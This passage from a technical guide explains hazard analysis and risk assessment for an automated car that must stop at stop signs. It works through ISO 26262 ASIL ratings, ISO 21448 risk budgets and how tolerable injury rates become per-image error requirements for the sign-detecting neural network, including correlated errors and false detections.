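Whether a hazard injures anyone depends on the situation, so the team pairs each hazard with driving situations. ISO 26262 calls such a pair a hazardous event. For example, entering a junction without stopping can kill someone if another car is crossing, but injures nobody if the junction is empty. Lindland takes the situations from the 36 pre-crash scenarios that NHTSA, the US road safety agency, uses to group accidents. These scenarios are a good check on a team's own list, but they come from accidents that mostly involved human drivers, and an automated car may crash in new ways.

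*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) gives a complete public example. It starts from the definition of a generic lane-centring system and derives 5 safety goals and 73 safety requirements.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

The team gives every hazardous event three ratings. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, set out the classes from the standard's first edition:

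| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) to the situation | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can |
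| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

Analysts look up the ASIL in a table of all combinations, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Any lower sum means QM ("quality management"), where ISO 26262 adds no requirements to the manufacturer's ordinary quality process. If any of the three numbers is zero, the event also gets no ASIL.

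Here are some illustrative ratings for the stop-sign car:

| Hazardous event | S | E | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters without stopping while a car crosses at 50 km/h | 3 | 4 | 3 | ASIL D |
| The same, in a version with a supervising driver | 3 | 4 | 2 | ASIL C |
| Enters without stopping, and the junction is empty | 0 | 4 | 3 | No ASIL |
| Brakes hard for a red advertisement while a car follows closely | 2 | 4 | 2 | ASIL B |
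| Stops with its front in the path of a cyclist | 2 | 3 | 2 | ASIL A |

The top row has severity 3 because a side impact at that speed can be fatal. Exposure is 4 because a car in town meets crossing traffic on almost every drive. Controllability is 3 because the crossing driver has priority, does not expect the car and sees it too late.

Finally, the team writes a safety goal, which is a requirement on the whole car, such as "The car shall not enter a junction with a stop sign before it has stopped (ASIL D)." The goal carries the highest ASIL among the events it covers. It isn't specific to the camera, so designers may meet it with a map, a second sensor or a lower speed.

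The ratings depend heavily on who makes them. Khastgir and colleagues asked twelve practitioners, in three groups, to rate two events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h: a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and unnecessary braking. In the first round, the groups gave three different results for each event. After some members switched groups, two groups rated the collision ASIL C and the third rated it QM. The researchers then handed out rules that tied severity and controllability to speeds and distances. By the last round, all groups agreed on ASIL A for unnecessary braking but still disagreed about the collision. The collision ratings varied most in exposure, for which the researchers had provided no rules because they had expected everyone to choose class 4.

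A sample of twelve people and two events is too small to estimate how large such disagreements usually are. It does show that one team's ASIL is weak evidence, particularly as Khastgir and colleagues also report that development costs push companies towards lower levels.

### Where the procedure strains

Because ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, a strict reader could exclude a stop missed in low sun from the HARA. The simplest remedy is to state the hazard without its cause, as Werling and colleagues do. For most hazards of a Level 3 car, they cannot rule out any type of cause. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) likewise combines the early steps of ISO 26262 with those of ISO 21448's predecessor, with hazards such as leaving the lane while the system is engaged. "The car enters the junction without stopping"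 already names no cause, so this one entry covers low sun, a wrong map and a stuck brake valve.

This remedy does not change the ratings themselves, and controllability is the next one affected. In a Level 2 car, which a driver must supervise constantly, the driver might brake in time. Nobody is supervising the stop-sign car, so only people outside it could prevent the harm. In practice, controllability will nearly always be rated 3, and the ASIL will then depend only on severity and exposure.

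A conventional HARA can still be workable in a small domain such as a motorway hard shoulder, which has far fewer situations than a town. In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) completed one for a vehicle that guards roadworks on hard shoulders without human supervision.

For an AI component, the most troublesome limitation is still that an ASIL sets development methods but no tolerable error rate. *Risk Management Core* (2023) observes that ISO 26262 does not disclose the accepted risk behind the levels or how much each level must reduce risk. The standard does give a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D, but this covers only random hardware failures and so does not apply to the network's errors.

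Exposure causes a subtler error. The procedure rates how often a situation occurs as if that had nothing to do with how often the car errs in it. Fog breaks this assumption, because it blinds the camera and also keeps the crossing driver from seeing the car in time. Suppose, as an illustration, that 5% of encounters with crossing traffic happen in fog. The car misses 10% of signs in fog and 0.1% otherwise, and a miss leads to a collision in 40% of cases in fog and 10% otherwise. An analyst who multiplies the averages gets

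0.595% × 11.5% ≈ 0.07% of encounters ending in a collision.

Treating fog and clear weather separately gives

0.05 × 10% × 40% + 0.95 × 0.1% × 10% ≈ 0.21%,

which is three times as much.

Exposure also depends on how the car drives. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car whose brakes can manage only 4 m/s². With a human driver this is a hazard, and an analyst can estimate exposure from how often drivers need to brake harder. An automated car that takes its weak brakes into account can keep more distance and will rarely need to brake harder, so exposure estimated from human driving does not apply to it. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) raises the same objection to a study that estimated exposure from experienced drivers on a prescribed route.

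### BMW's hazard scenarios

Werling and colleagues describe a framework for BMW's first Level 3 car that keeps the outline of a HARA but makes it quantitative. A hazard scenario describes only the traffic situation, and the analyst assesses it together with one undesired behaviour of the car. The description includes circumstances that change the consequences of the behaviour and omits those that only trigger it. Rain can make late braking more likely, but in their example it does not change the resulting collision, so the analyst leaves it out at this stage. This keeps the number of scenarios manageable, though they know of no method guaranteed to find every one.

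For a short-lived scenario, they estimate the rate of injuries as

λ(injury) = λ(scenario) × p(behaviour) × p(collision) × p(injury),

where each probability assumes that the preceding step has happened. If the danger is present for long periods, as when following a truck, they use the share of driving time spent in the scenario and an hourly rate for the behaviour. The stop-sign car needs both forms. A missed sign gets a probability per junction, while braking for no reason can happen at any moment and gets a rate per hour.

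The team begins by assuming that the car always behaves wrongly and examines the consequences. In one of BMW's examples, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead. This is so rare that, even if the car never reacts, the estimated rate of severe injuries is only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and the team accepts the risk. If the risk is too high, the team either changes the product or writes a safety requirement. Werling and colleagues describe dropping automatic lane changes because the required failure rate looked unrealistic for the planned sensors.

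The stop-sign hazard needs a requirement. Suppose the car meets a conflicting vehicle at a stop sign once every 10 hours, with a 50% chance of a collision if it fails to stop and a 10% chance that a collision causes severe injury. A car that never stopped would then cause a severe injury every 200 hours on average. The team could also restrict the product to junctions whose stop signs appear on a checked map, which would make failures to stop less likely without changing the network.

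The ASIL and the required performance are only loosely connected, as another BMW example shows. A stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane, which happens about once in 50 hours. With a budget of one death in a billion hours for this scenario, the car may fail to react only once in two million encounters. Yet the scenario's ratings of S3, E2 and C3 make it ASIL B, a middling level. Werling and colleagues therefore use the probability as a performance target and the ASIL to choose development methods.

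They would prefer ISO to publish a mapping between ASILs and failure rates, as IEC 61508 does for its own levels. They object that the present table assumes one fixed level of accepted risk, regardless of how safely people drive on the roads in question or how many hazards the car has. The ASIL also tends to rise with hours of use per year, although a requirement based on comparison with human drivers over the same hours would not.

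The multiplication is still wrong when fog affects several factors at once. Werling and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend cautious estimates, a more detailed model or a split into sub-scenarios. For the stop-sign car, separate scenarios for fog and clear weather would correct the calculation above. But the team has to notice the fog, and a rule to omit circumstances that only provoke an error can lead it to discard fog along with rain. An analyst should ask whether each omitted circumstance also affects the people outside the car.

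### Budgets for classes of harm

Warg and colleagues replace the ASIL with a Quantitative Risk Norm, which sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injury, severe injury and death. They then divide all conceivable incidents into types, by who collides with whom and at what speed. Each type becomes one safety goal with its own permitted frequency. For each class of consequence, the combined contributions of all incident types must stay below the maximum frequency.

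One invented example is a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h. If 70% of such collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones, then 70% of the permitted collision frequency counts against the limit for light injuries and 30% against the limit for moderate injuries. The safety goal is essentially to keep the frequency of such collisions below the permitted level.

Suppose the manufacturer of the stop-sign car allows fewer than 10 severe injuries per billion hours. It might assign 4 to collisions with crossing cars, 3 to collisions with pedestrians and cyclists and 2 to rear-end collisions, and keep the rest in reserve. Injuries from collisions with crossing cars count towards the same 4 whether the cause is a programming error, a broken part or a missed sign. The goal does not depend on an assumed exposure, so a car that has fewer conflicts because it approaches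 junctions slowly can meet it more easily.

The classification of outcomes can be complete by construction, because every collision involves some other party and some speed, but no list of driving situations can be guaranteed complete. The norm ensures that a crash caused by low sun counts against a budget, but it does not help an engineer foresee the low sun. Warg and colleagues accept this and move the analysis of situations into the design work, where exposure must be considered again. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022), which builds on the norm, relies on assumed rates of meeting pedestrians on urban roads and highways to work out how often an encounter may end in an impact. *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, proposes that the car assess whether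 it meets the norm while driving, using current conditions and its own capability.

The injury budget also leaves a gap in the stop-sign example, because a car that runs the sign at an empty junction uses none of the budget, yet it breaks the law and would alarm anyone who saw it. Warg and colleagues provide classes for incidents without injury, such as forcing others into an emergency manoeuvre, but these don't apply when no other road users are present. A manufacturer would have to add traffic offences as a separate class or keep the original safety goal alongside the norm.

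Warg and colleagues expect some people to object to a document that states how many people a car may kill or injure per hour of operation. They answer that present standards do the same implicitly. That is a fair reply, and an explicit budget at least lets a reviewer see who bears the risk. They warn, for instance, against meeting the total by assigning all the permitted deaths to collisions with children on the grounds that those are harder to avoid.

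### Attacks and limitations of the network

Exposure classes are poorly suited to deliberate attacks such as tape on a stop sign. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) therefore combines a HARA with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, which rates the impact and feasibility of an attack. The paper applies the two analyses to five limitations of the networks that perceive the road: poor generalisation to new conditions, heavy computing demands, lack of explainability, physically implausible outputs and lack of robustness to small changes in the input.

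The joint safety and security analysis finds generalisation and robustness the most critical. In the security part, all the threats listed for these two carry a high risk, including a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road. Implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in the air, matter less for safety than for security. The joint analysis is useful for the stop-sign car because it considers an unfamiliar sign and a taped sign together, and a measure such as a map check may help with both.

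Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the risk levels on their own judgement, without incident data or validation by several experts. Given the results of Khastgir and colleagues, this is a serious limitation. Their assumptions about the driver also differ between some ratings. For implausible outputs they assume that a driver may regain control, but for manipulated inputs they assume a Level 4 car with no driver to fall back on. Lack of explainability is a reason engineers overlook errors, rather than something a car does on the road. The assessment is therefore better used to help find causes than to rank vehicle hazards.

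### Components without an ASIL

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, argues that a team should not stop work because an event is rated QM. Its example is a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but the system places it on the motorway and offers the function. The ratings are S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, giving QM. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, despite the low exposure, because the event can injure someone and people cannot always control it.

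In one place the paper requires either severity or controllability to be above zero, but its worked table requires both. Requiring both makes more sense, because there is no need to assess injuries for an event that injures nobody.

In a supervised version of the stop-sign car, a team might give the same three ratings to driving past a road worker's hand-held sign. ISO 26262 would then require only ordinary quality management, even though the network may fail on most such signs. The paper gives a convincing reason to investigate further, but it does not show that the risk in its own example is unacceptable, because it assumes that result to illustrate the next steps.

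### Signs of a poor HARA

A reviewer who did not take part in the analysis can still find many of its weaknesses from the finished tables:

- The hazard column names parts, as in "camera misses sign". Other causes of the same behaviour are then probably absent.
- Every entry is about the car failing to act. There should also be entries for acting without reason, too early or too late.
- The situations are suspiciously narrow. "Cyclist at a junction, at dusk, on a wet road" may deserve E2 where "cyclist at a junction" deserves E4. Cutting one common situation into rare pieces can turn ASIL D into ASIL B while the car stays exactly as dangerous. The reviewer should put the pieces back together and rate the whole.
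- Controllability is below 3 although nobody in the car is watching, or it is 1 and there is no evidence that 99 people in 100 would cope.
- The ratings have no written reasons, or many of them fall just short of the next ASIL. Khastgir and colleagues consider a second full team too expensive for the car industry, but a reviewer can have a few outsiders rate five or six events again.
- A safety goal prescribes a solution, such as a minimum camera resolution, or someone has quoted an ASIL as proof that an error rate is low enough.
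- Events end at QM with no reference to ISO 21448.
- The document has not changed since the concept phase. Werling and colleagues treat their early estimates as provisional and revise them as data arrive. If the stop-sign car now also drives on country roads, where crossing traffic is much faster, the old severity and controllability ratings need another look.

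## From a tolerable risk to an error rate for the AI component

The safety goals from a hazard analysis apply to the whole car, but the developers of the stop-sign network need a number to test it against. To get one, an analyst decides how much harm the car may cause, works out how often it could drive past a stop sign without exceeding that limit, and converts the result into an error rate for single images. The last step is the least reliable because it depends on how strongly errors in successive images are correlated.

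### Choosing an acceptance criterion

ISO defines an unreasonable risk as one that society's moral standards make unacceptable in a given context. An acceptance criterion therefore contains a value judgement, even if its figures look precise. The criterion does not have to be a number. In one of ISO's examples, a lane-keeping assistant steers when it should not, and engineers could compare the disturbance with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to control. The stop-sign car needs a rate because it has no driver to take control and its errors are statistical.

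Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list four principles that ISO 21448 offers for setting the criterion. Each has a strength and a weakness for an automated car:

| Principle | What it demands | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Less harm with the system than without it | Accident statistics supply the benchmark | An average can hide a group that is worse off |
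| At least as good overall (GAMAB) | No more risk than a comparable existing system | Builds on a record of real use | A new function may have no predecessor |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | Only a small addition to the lowest natural death rate of any age group | Does not depend on how dangerous traffic is today | Covers deaths, and needs conversion from years of life to hours of driving |
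| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Further reduction until the cost is out of proportion to the benefit | Asks for improvement even below the benchmark | Gives no fixed figure to design for |

A manufacturer can combine them, for instance by taking the human accident rate as an upper limit and reducing the risk further wherever the cost is reasonable. For a new kind of automated car, the most practical start is a comparison with human drivers, because accident statistics exist for them and hardly any comparable product has a long record.

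Werling and colleagues chose a positive risk balance for BMW's car and added a safety factor k greater than 1. For each level of injury they require

k × λ(car) < λ(human),

where λ is the number of injuries per hour. They count only crashes that the automated car itself causes. In their invented example, people driving manually for a billion hours suffer 750 light injuries, 140 severe ones and 10 deaths. The human rate of severe or fatal injuries is then 150 in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the car has to stay below that by the factor k.

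The result depends on which human driving the analyst uses for comparison. If a manufacturer restricts its car to easy roads, the car must be safer than human drivers on those same roads, where people also crash less. This restriction can therefore make the criterion stricter, as Werling and colleagues point out. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car that is only slightly safer than average may still be more dangerous than an alert person. A larger safety factor can allow for this.

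An average can also hide a concentrated risk. Suppose the stop-sign car is safer than human drivers overall but fails at almost every hand-held sign outside schools. It would achieve a positive risk balance while endangering children. To guard against this, ISO 21448, as quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, requires that the developer not only meet the acceptance criteria but also know of no scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. The same paper observes that the standard's binding clauses don't require anyone to quantify risk, although nearly all their examples of criteria are quantitative.

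Suppose people driving in towns cause 9 × 10⁻⁷ injuries of any severity per hour. With a safety factor of 3, the stop-sign car may cause 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The manufacturer allots a third of that to missed stop signs, which is 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, or one in ten million hours.

### From injuries to missed signs

The crudest way to use such a limit is to treat every instance of the hazardous behaviour as if it injured someone. In an example about emergency braking systems, ISO 21448 similarly limits unnecessary braking to the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, calculated as the number of such collisions in a year divided by the distance all vehicles drove that year. Betschinske and colleagues note that this is cautious, because most unnecessary braking does not cause a collision. Treating every missed stop sign as an injury would allow the stop-sign car to miss one sign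 in ten million hours.

Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 contains a less severe method, and both Betschinske and colleagues and *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* reproduce its equation:

A(H) = R(HB) × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C).

A(H) is the tolerable rate of harm, and R(HB) is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. P(E|HB) is the probability that the behaviour happens in a situation where it can do harm, P(C|E) the probability that nobody then manages to avoid the crash, and P(S|C) the probability that the crash causes the injury in question. The letters stand for exposure, controllability and severity, the same quantities that a HARA sorts into classes. Solving for the behaviour gives

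R(HB) = A(H) / [P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)].

In the stop-sign example, suppose that somebody is crossing in 10% of the cases in which the car misses a sign, that half of these encounters end in a collision, and that 20% of the collisions injure someone. The product of the three factors is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, so only one missed sign in a hundred leads to an injury. The car may therefore miss signs at a rate of

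10⁻⁷ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or once in 100,000 hours.

The network's developers cannot test against a rate per hour without knowing how many signs the car meets. ISO 21448 also covers this step. Betschinske and colleagues describe how an analyst can split the rate of a hazardous behaviour into the frequency of the event that makes it possible and the probability of the behaviour at each such event. If the car meets five stop signs an hour, it may miss

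10⁻⁵ / 5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ of them,

or one in 500,000.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* raises three objections to the equation. One is that the last factor should strictly be the probability of injury given the crash, the dangerous situation and the behaviour together, because these can be linked. Likewise, the 10% above has to be the share of missed signs at which somebody is crossing. If low sun during the winter rush hour causes most of the misses, that share will be far higher than 10%. Fog created a similar link in the hazard analysis.

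The equation also covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same injury. The stop-sign car can hit a crossing cyclist because it misses the sign or because it sees the sign too late and stops in the cyclist's path. The paper therefore proposes adding up all known combinations of a triggering condition T, a behaviour B and a hazardous event E:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(harm|E,B,T).

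The sum is an upper limit because some combinations can occur together, so adding them counts the overlap more than once. The sum covers only combinations that somebody has thought of.

The third objection is that all the factors depend on the car, as exposure does in a HARA, whereas ISO's example takes them from field data. If the manufacturer of the stop-sign car updates the route planner and the car begins to use busier junctions, the 10% may become 20%. The network would then be allowed to miss only one sign in a million, even though nobody has changed it.

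The method can still be useful despite these objections, but each factor needs its own evidence, and the analyst has to revise the factors when the car or its use changes. Betschinske and colleagues add that the equation does not include confidence levels. They think the omission may be acceptable for setting a threshold, but that including them would strengthen the argument.

The limit of one sign in 500,000 also has to cover broken parts and programming errors, so the AI component can account for only part of it unless something else in the car catches some of its errors.

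### How many images the car gets

A camera delivers many images of each sign, and the car can still stop in time if the network misses the sign in some of them. How many it can miss depends on how far away the network can first recognise the sign and the distance the car needs to stop.

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, base a test criterion for stop-sign detectors on the second distance. Their work comes from NIST, the US standards institute. They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

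d = v × r / 3.6 + v² / (250 × f),

where v is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At about 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, the car needs 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on very slippery wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

Suppose the network can recognise a sign from 80 metres and processes ten images a second. The car then has about four seconds, or 40 images, before it must start to react on the dry road, and about 22 images on the wet road. The example requirement that the network confirm a sign by the time the car is 40 metres from the line would be enough on the dry road but not on the wet one.

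Vassilev and colleagues tested five object detectors, mostly in simulation, and found that fog and low sun reduced performance most and that these effects grew with distance. Bad weather can make the road slippery as well as reduce visibility. The car must then recognise a sign from further away, where poor visibility affects the detector more. An analyst who combines a dry-road stopping distance with an error rate averaged over all weather will miss this connection.

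### Requirements for a single image

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, carries a vehicle requirement down to images for BSI's example of a traffic-sign detector. The vehicle-level analysis yields a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of signs on such a distance gives a probability per sign. The system architect then uses the image rate and the decision software to specify how many images must contain a detection, and the braking performance in bad conditions determines how early the detections must come. This leads to three requirements:

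- The component detects stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the images in which one exists within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the component does not detect one, with a probability above 99% per image.
- The component places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, since a sign in the wrong place may seem to apply to the wrong lane.

Hawkins shows which considerations belong in the derivation but does not specify the permissible number of misses, so readers cannot recalculate the 95%. The use case can serve as a template for the argument, but a team that copied its figures would have no justification for its requirement.

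Pai gives the arithmetic for the detector of no-entry signs at airports. The system warns pilots who are about to taxi into a restricted area. Because the pilots also watch for the signs, the safety assessment rates a malfunction of the warning as minor, which in aviation permits a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the AI component misses. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.

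The taxiing speed, the pilot's reaction time, the braking performance and a detection distance of 85 metres allow for 12 images. The component confirms a sign if it detects it in at least 6 of them, in any order, so it fails if there are 7 or more misses. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the probability of losing the sign is

P(lost) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

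where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down and requires that the network miss the sign in at most 10% of images. At 10%, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

The improvement from a network that misses one image in ten to a system that loses one sign in 20,000 comes entirely from assuming that successive images are independent. They are not, so Pai allows engineers to use the formula to specify requirements but not to verify them. Verification has to use real, related images.

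That restriction is essential. A network that misses one sign in ten in all 12 of its images, and never errs on the others, meets the single-image requirement exactly but loses 500 times as many signs as the safety objective permits. Pai keeps the limit on lost signs as a separate requirement, and a test on complete approaches would reveal the failure. A team that gave its supplier only the per-image figure would have no requirement that rules out such a network.

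### When errors come in runs

The stop-sign car has a much stricter target than Pai's system. Suppose its component needs detections in six of ten images and the network misses the sign in 5% of images, as Hawkins' first requirement permits. The component then loses the sign if the network misses it five times or more. If the errors are independent, the probability is

Σ C(10, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ⁱ ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, for i from 5 to 10,

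or about 6.4 signs in 100,000. If the errors are fully dependent, the network detects a sign either in all ten images or in none, and the component loses 5 signs in 100. The error rate per image is identical in both cases, but the second component loses nearly 800 times as many signs. Both exceed the target of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the first by a factor of 32 and the second by a factor of 25,000.

Real networks fall somewhere in between, and a little dependence between errors is enough to greatly increase the number of signs lost. Suppose one sign in a hundred is half hidden by a branch, and the network misses such signs in half of the images. It misses all other signs in about 4.5% of images, so the average is still 5%. Even if the errors are independent once we know which kind of sign it is, the component loses about 6 signs in 1,000, nearly all of them behind branches. This is roughly a hundred times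 as many as the simple formula predicts.

There are good reasons to expect this pattern. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that whether a detector finds an object depends largely on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, so a detector that misses it once will probably miss it again. The paper models this with a hidden state for each object, detectable or not, which can change from one moment to the next. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for missed objects in lidar data, notes that failures often develop gradually as something blocks the view or a sensor degrades.

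How strongly errors depend on each other also varies with their cause. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) consider a car that misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. They treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent, because the drops or flakes differ from one image to the next, but errors caused by the vehicle's reflective surface as persistent, because the surface stays the same. A single formula for all conditions would therefore be wrong for the stop-sign network, since camera noise may come close to the independent case, while a branch or low sun comes close to the dependent one.

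Several simulation studies support setting a separate limit on the length of a run of errors. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that when a car follows another, the length of detection gaps affects collisions much more than the overall detection rate. A car with a poor detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, and 27.3% of the simulation runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

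*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives a limit on consecutive missed detections for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The software stops tracking the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If errors were independent and occurred 5% of the time, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 0.05¹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. That figure is not credible for a real camera, because a single patch of glare could cause all 14 misses.

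These results concern vehicles ahead, and stop signs are somewhat different. A run of misses at 80 metres does no harm if the network detects the sign reliably from 70 metres, but a run that lasts until the car can no longer stop at the sign is dangerous. Counting the signs confirmed in time distinguishes these cases, provided the test team uses complete approaches to a sign instead of shuffled images. Developers can still use the per-image rate as a quick check during training.

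If the errors were independent, the developers could meet the target for missed signs by requiring only four detections in ten instead of six. The component would then miss about 8 signs in 100 million. If the errors were fully dependent, changing this threshold would not help, because a sign that the network never detects fails any such test. Only a channel that does not share the weakness can help, and for a stop sign the obvious candidate is a map. Werling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for their partly blocked lane and combined camera, radar and lidar. How much a second channel helps depends on how often both channels fail together, which the fault tree has to address.

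### False detections

Requiring fewer detections also makes the component more likely to confirm a sign that does not exist. A false stop risks a rear-end collision, and Hawkins notes that it can also provoke other drivers into overtaking suddenly.

The ISO 21448 factorisation also applies to false stops. Suppose the manufacturer allows another 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour for them. Suppose also that a vehicle is following closely in 20% of false stops, that it hits the car in 10% of those cases, and that 10% of the collisions injure someone. The probability that a false stop injures someone is then 0.002, so the car may stop falsely at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or once in 20,000 hours. This limit is per hour rather than per sign because the car can mistake something for a stop sign anywhere.

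The following table assumes independent errors, with the network missing 5% of real signs per image and reporting a false one in 1% of images, the limits in Hawkins' first two requirements:

| Detections required in ten images | Probability of losing a real sign | Probability of confirming a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
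| 6 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At ten images a second, an hour contains 3,600 separate groups of ten. If four detections are required, the car would confirm a false sign about once in 140 hours, which is far too often. With five, it would do so about once in 11,500 hours, which is still more often than the limit allows, and it would also miss slightly too many real signs. With six, it would meet the limit for false stops but miss too many real signs. No row meets both limits, so the car needs another source of information even under the favourable assumption.

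False detections come in runs too. A red advertisement that resembles a stop sign in one image will probably resemble one in the next. If the false detections all came in runs of ten, a rate of 1% per image would produce 36 false signs an hour. If errors were independent and six detections were required, the same rate would produce fewer than one false sign in a million hours. Hawkins' second requirement is therefore nearly meaningless as a safety limit unless the team also knows how false detections cluster.

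Pai leaves false detections to future work and admits that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic. In Hawkins, the developers deal with false detections when they choose between trained models. They train many candidates, discard those that fail the requirements, pick the one with the best trade-off between false and missed detections, and record their reasons. The best trade-off depends on the consequences in traffic, so the developers need the two limits from the vehicle-level analysis before they choose. Better training or a better camera can reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving a threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

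### Counting the errors that matter

Developers usually compare detectors by an average score. The best known is mean average precision, which combines the share of objects a detector finds, the share of its detections that are correct, and how well its boxes fit. Hawkins combines all three requirements for the sign detector into one such score, which must be at least 0.90 in rain, fog, glare and darkness and when signs are partly hidden or damaged.

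A single score is convenient, but a component can pass on that score and still fail a requirement behind it. A detector that found 92% of stop signs without ever raising a false alarm, but could not find the other 8% at any setting, would have an average precision for stop signs of about 0.92. It would pass, although it falls short of the 95% in the first requirement. Hawkins says that developers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three original requirements. Here they could not, and it would be better to test the three separately.

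Average scores also give the same weight to a missed sign on a side road as to a missed sign on the car's own path. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 stop signs, 100 of them on the car's own path. One detector misses 30 signs, all on other roads, and another misses 10, all on the car's path. The second has the better score, 99% against 97%, but it misses 10% of the signs that the car has to obey.

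In *The missing link*, Salay and colleagues cite a published safety case template with a sample claim about the number of crashes per million miles and another about the share of images in which a detector identifies traffic lights, but nothing in the template connects the two. They developed their method to close this gap. Their own template connects the two kinds of claim through what they call hazardous misperception patterns, which pair a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it.

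For the stop-sign car, the situation might be "approaching a stop sign while somebody is crossing" and the pattern "no confirmation before the last point at which the car can stop". The probability of a crash is then the probability of the situation, times the probability of the pattern in that situation, times the probability that the pattern leads to a crash. The analyst may set the last factor to 1 to be cautious. The middle factor is the one that the network's developers can influence, and the template splits it by the conditions that affect perception:

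P(pattern) = Σ P(pattern | condition) × P(condition),

with every probability taken within the situation. If one sign in a hundred stands against low sun, the developers could allow one miss in 10,000 there and one in a million elsewhere. Together these use up the 2 × 10⁻⁶. Half of the allowance goes to 1% of the signs, which tells the team where improvement is worth most.

For each condition, a further formula links the pattern to errors in single images, and at this step the analyst has to state whether the errors are independent. The resulting measures count only errors that belong to a dangerous pattern, such as a missed vehicle within 20 metres. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies the template and counts a missed car only if it lies inside a region of interest ahead. The template suits networks that developers retrain often, because most of the argument stays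 the same and the team only has to measure the errors in single images again.

The method shows where an argument is missing but does not supply it. For dependent errors, Salay and colleagues call for a linking formula but give no general one. Their template also requires an estimate of the crashes that no listed pattern covers. NHTSA's pre-crash scenarios account for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and Salay and colleagues suggest that this could justify an estimate of 0.6% if automated cars crash in the same ways as people do.

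Counting only relevant errors also lets developers exclude inconvenient errors by defining relevance too narrowly. If the region of interest for stop signs ended at 40 metres, a network that recognised every sign only at 39 metres would have a perfect score, but the car would fail to stop at junctions on a wet road. An assessor should ask how the team derived the region from the stopping distance, and for which road surface.

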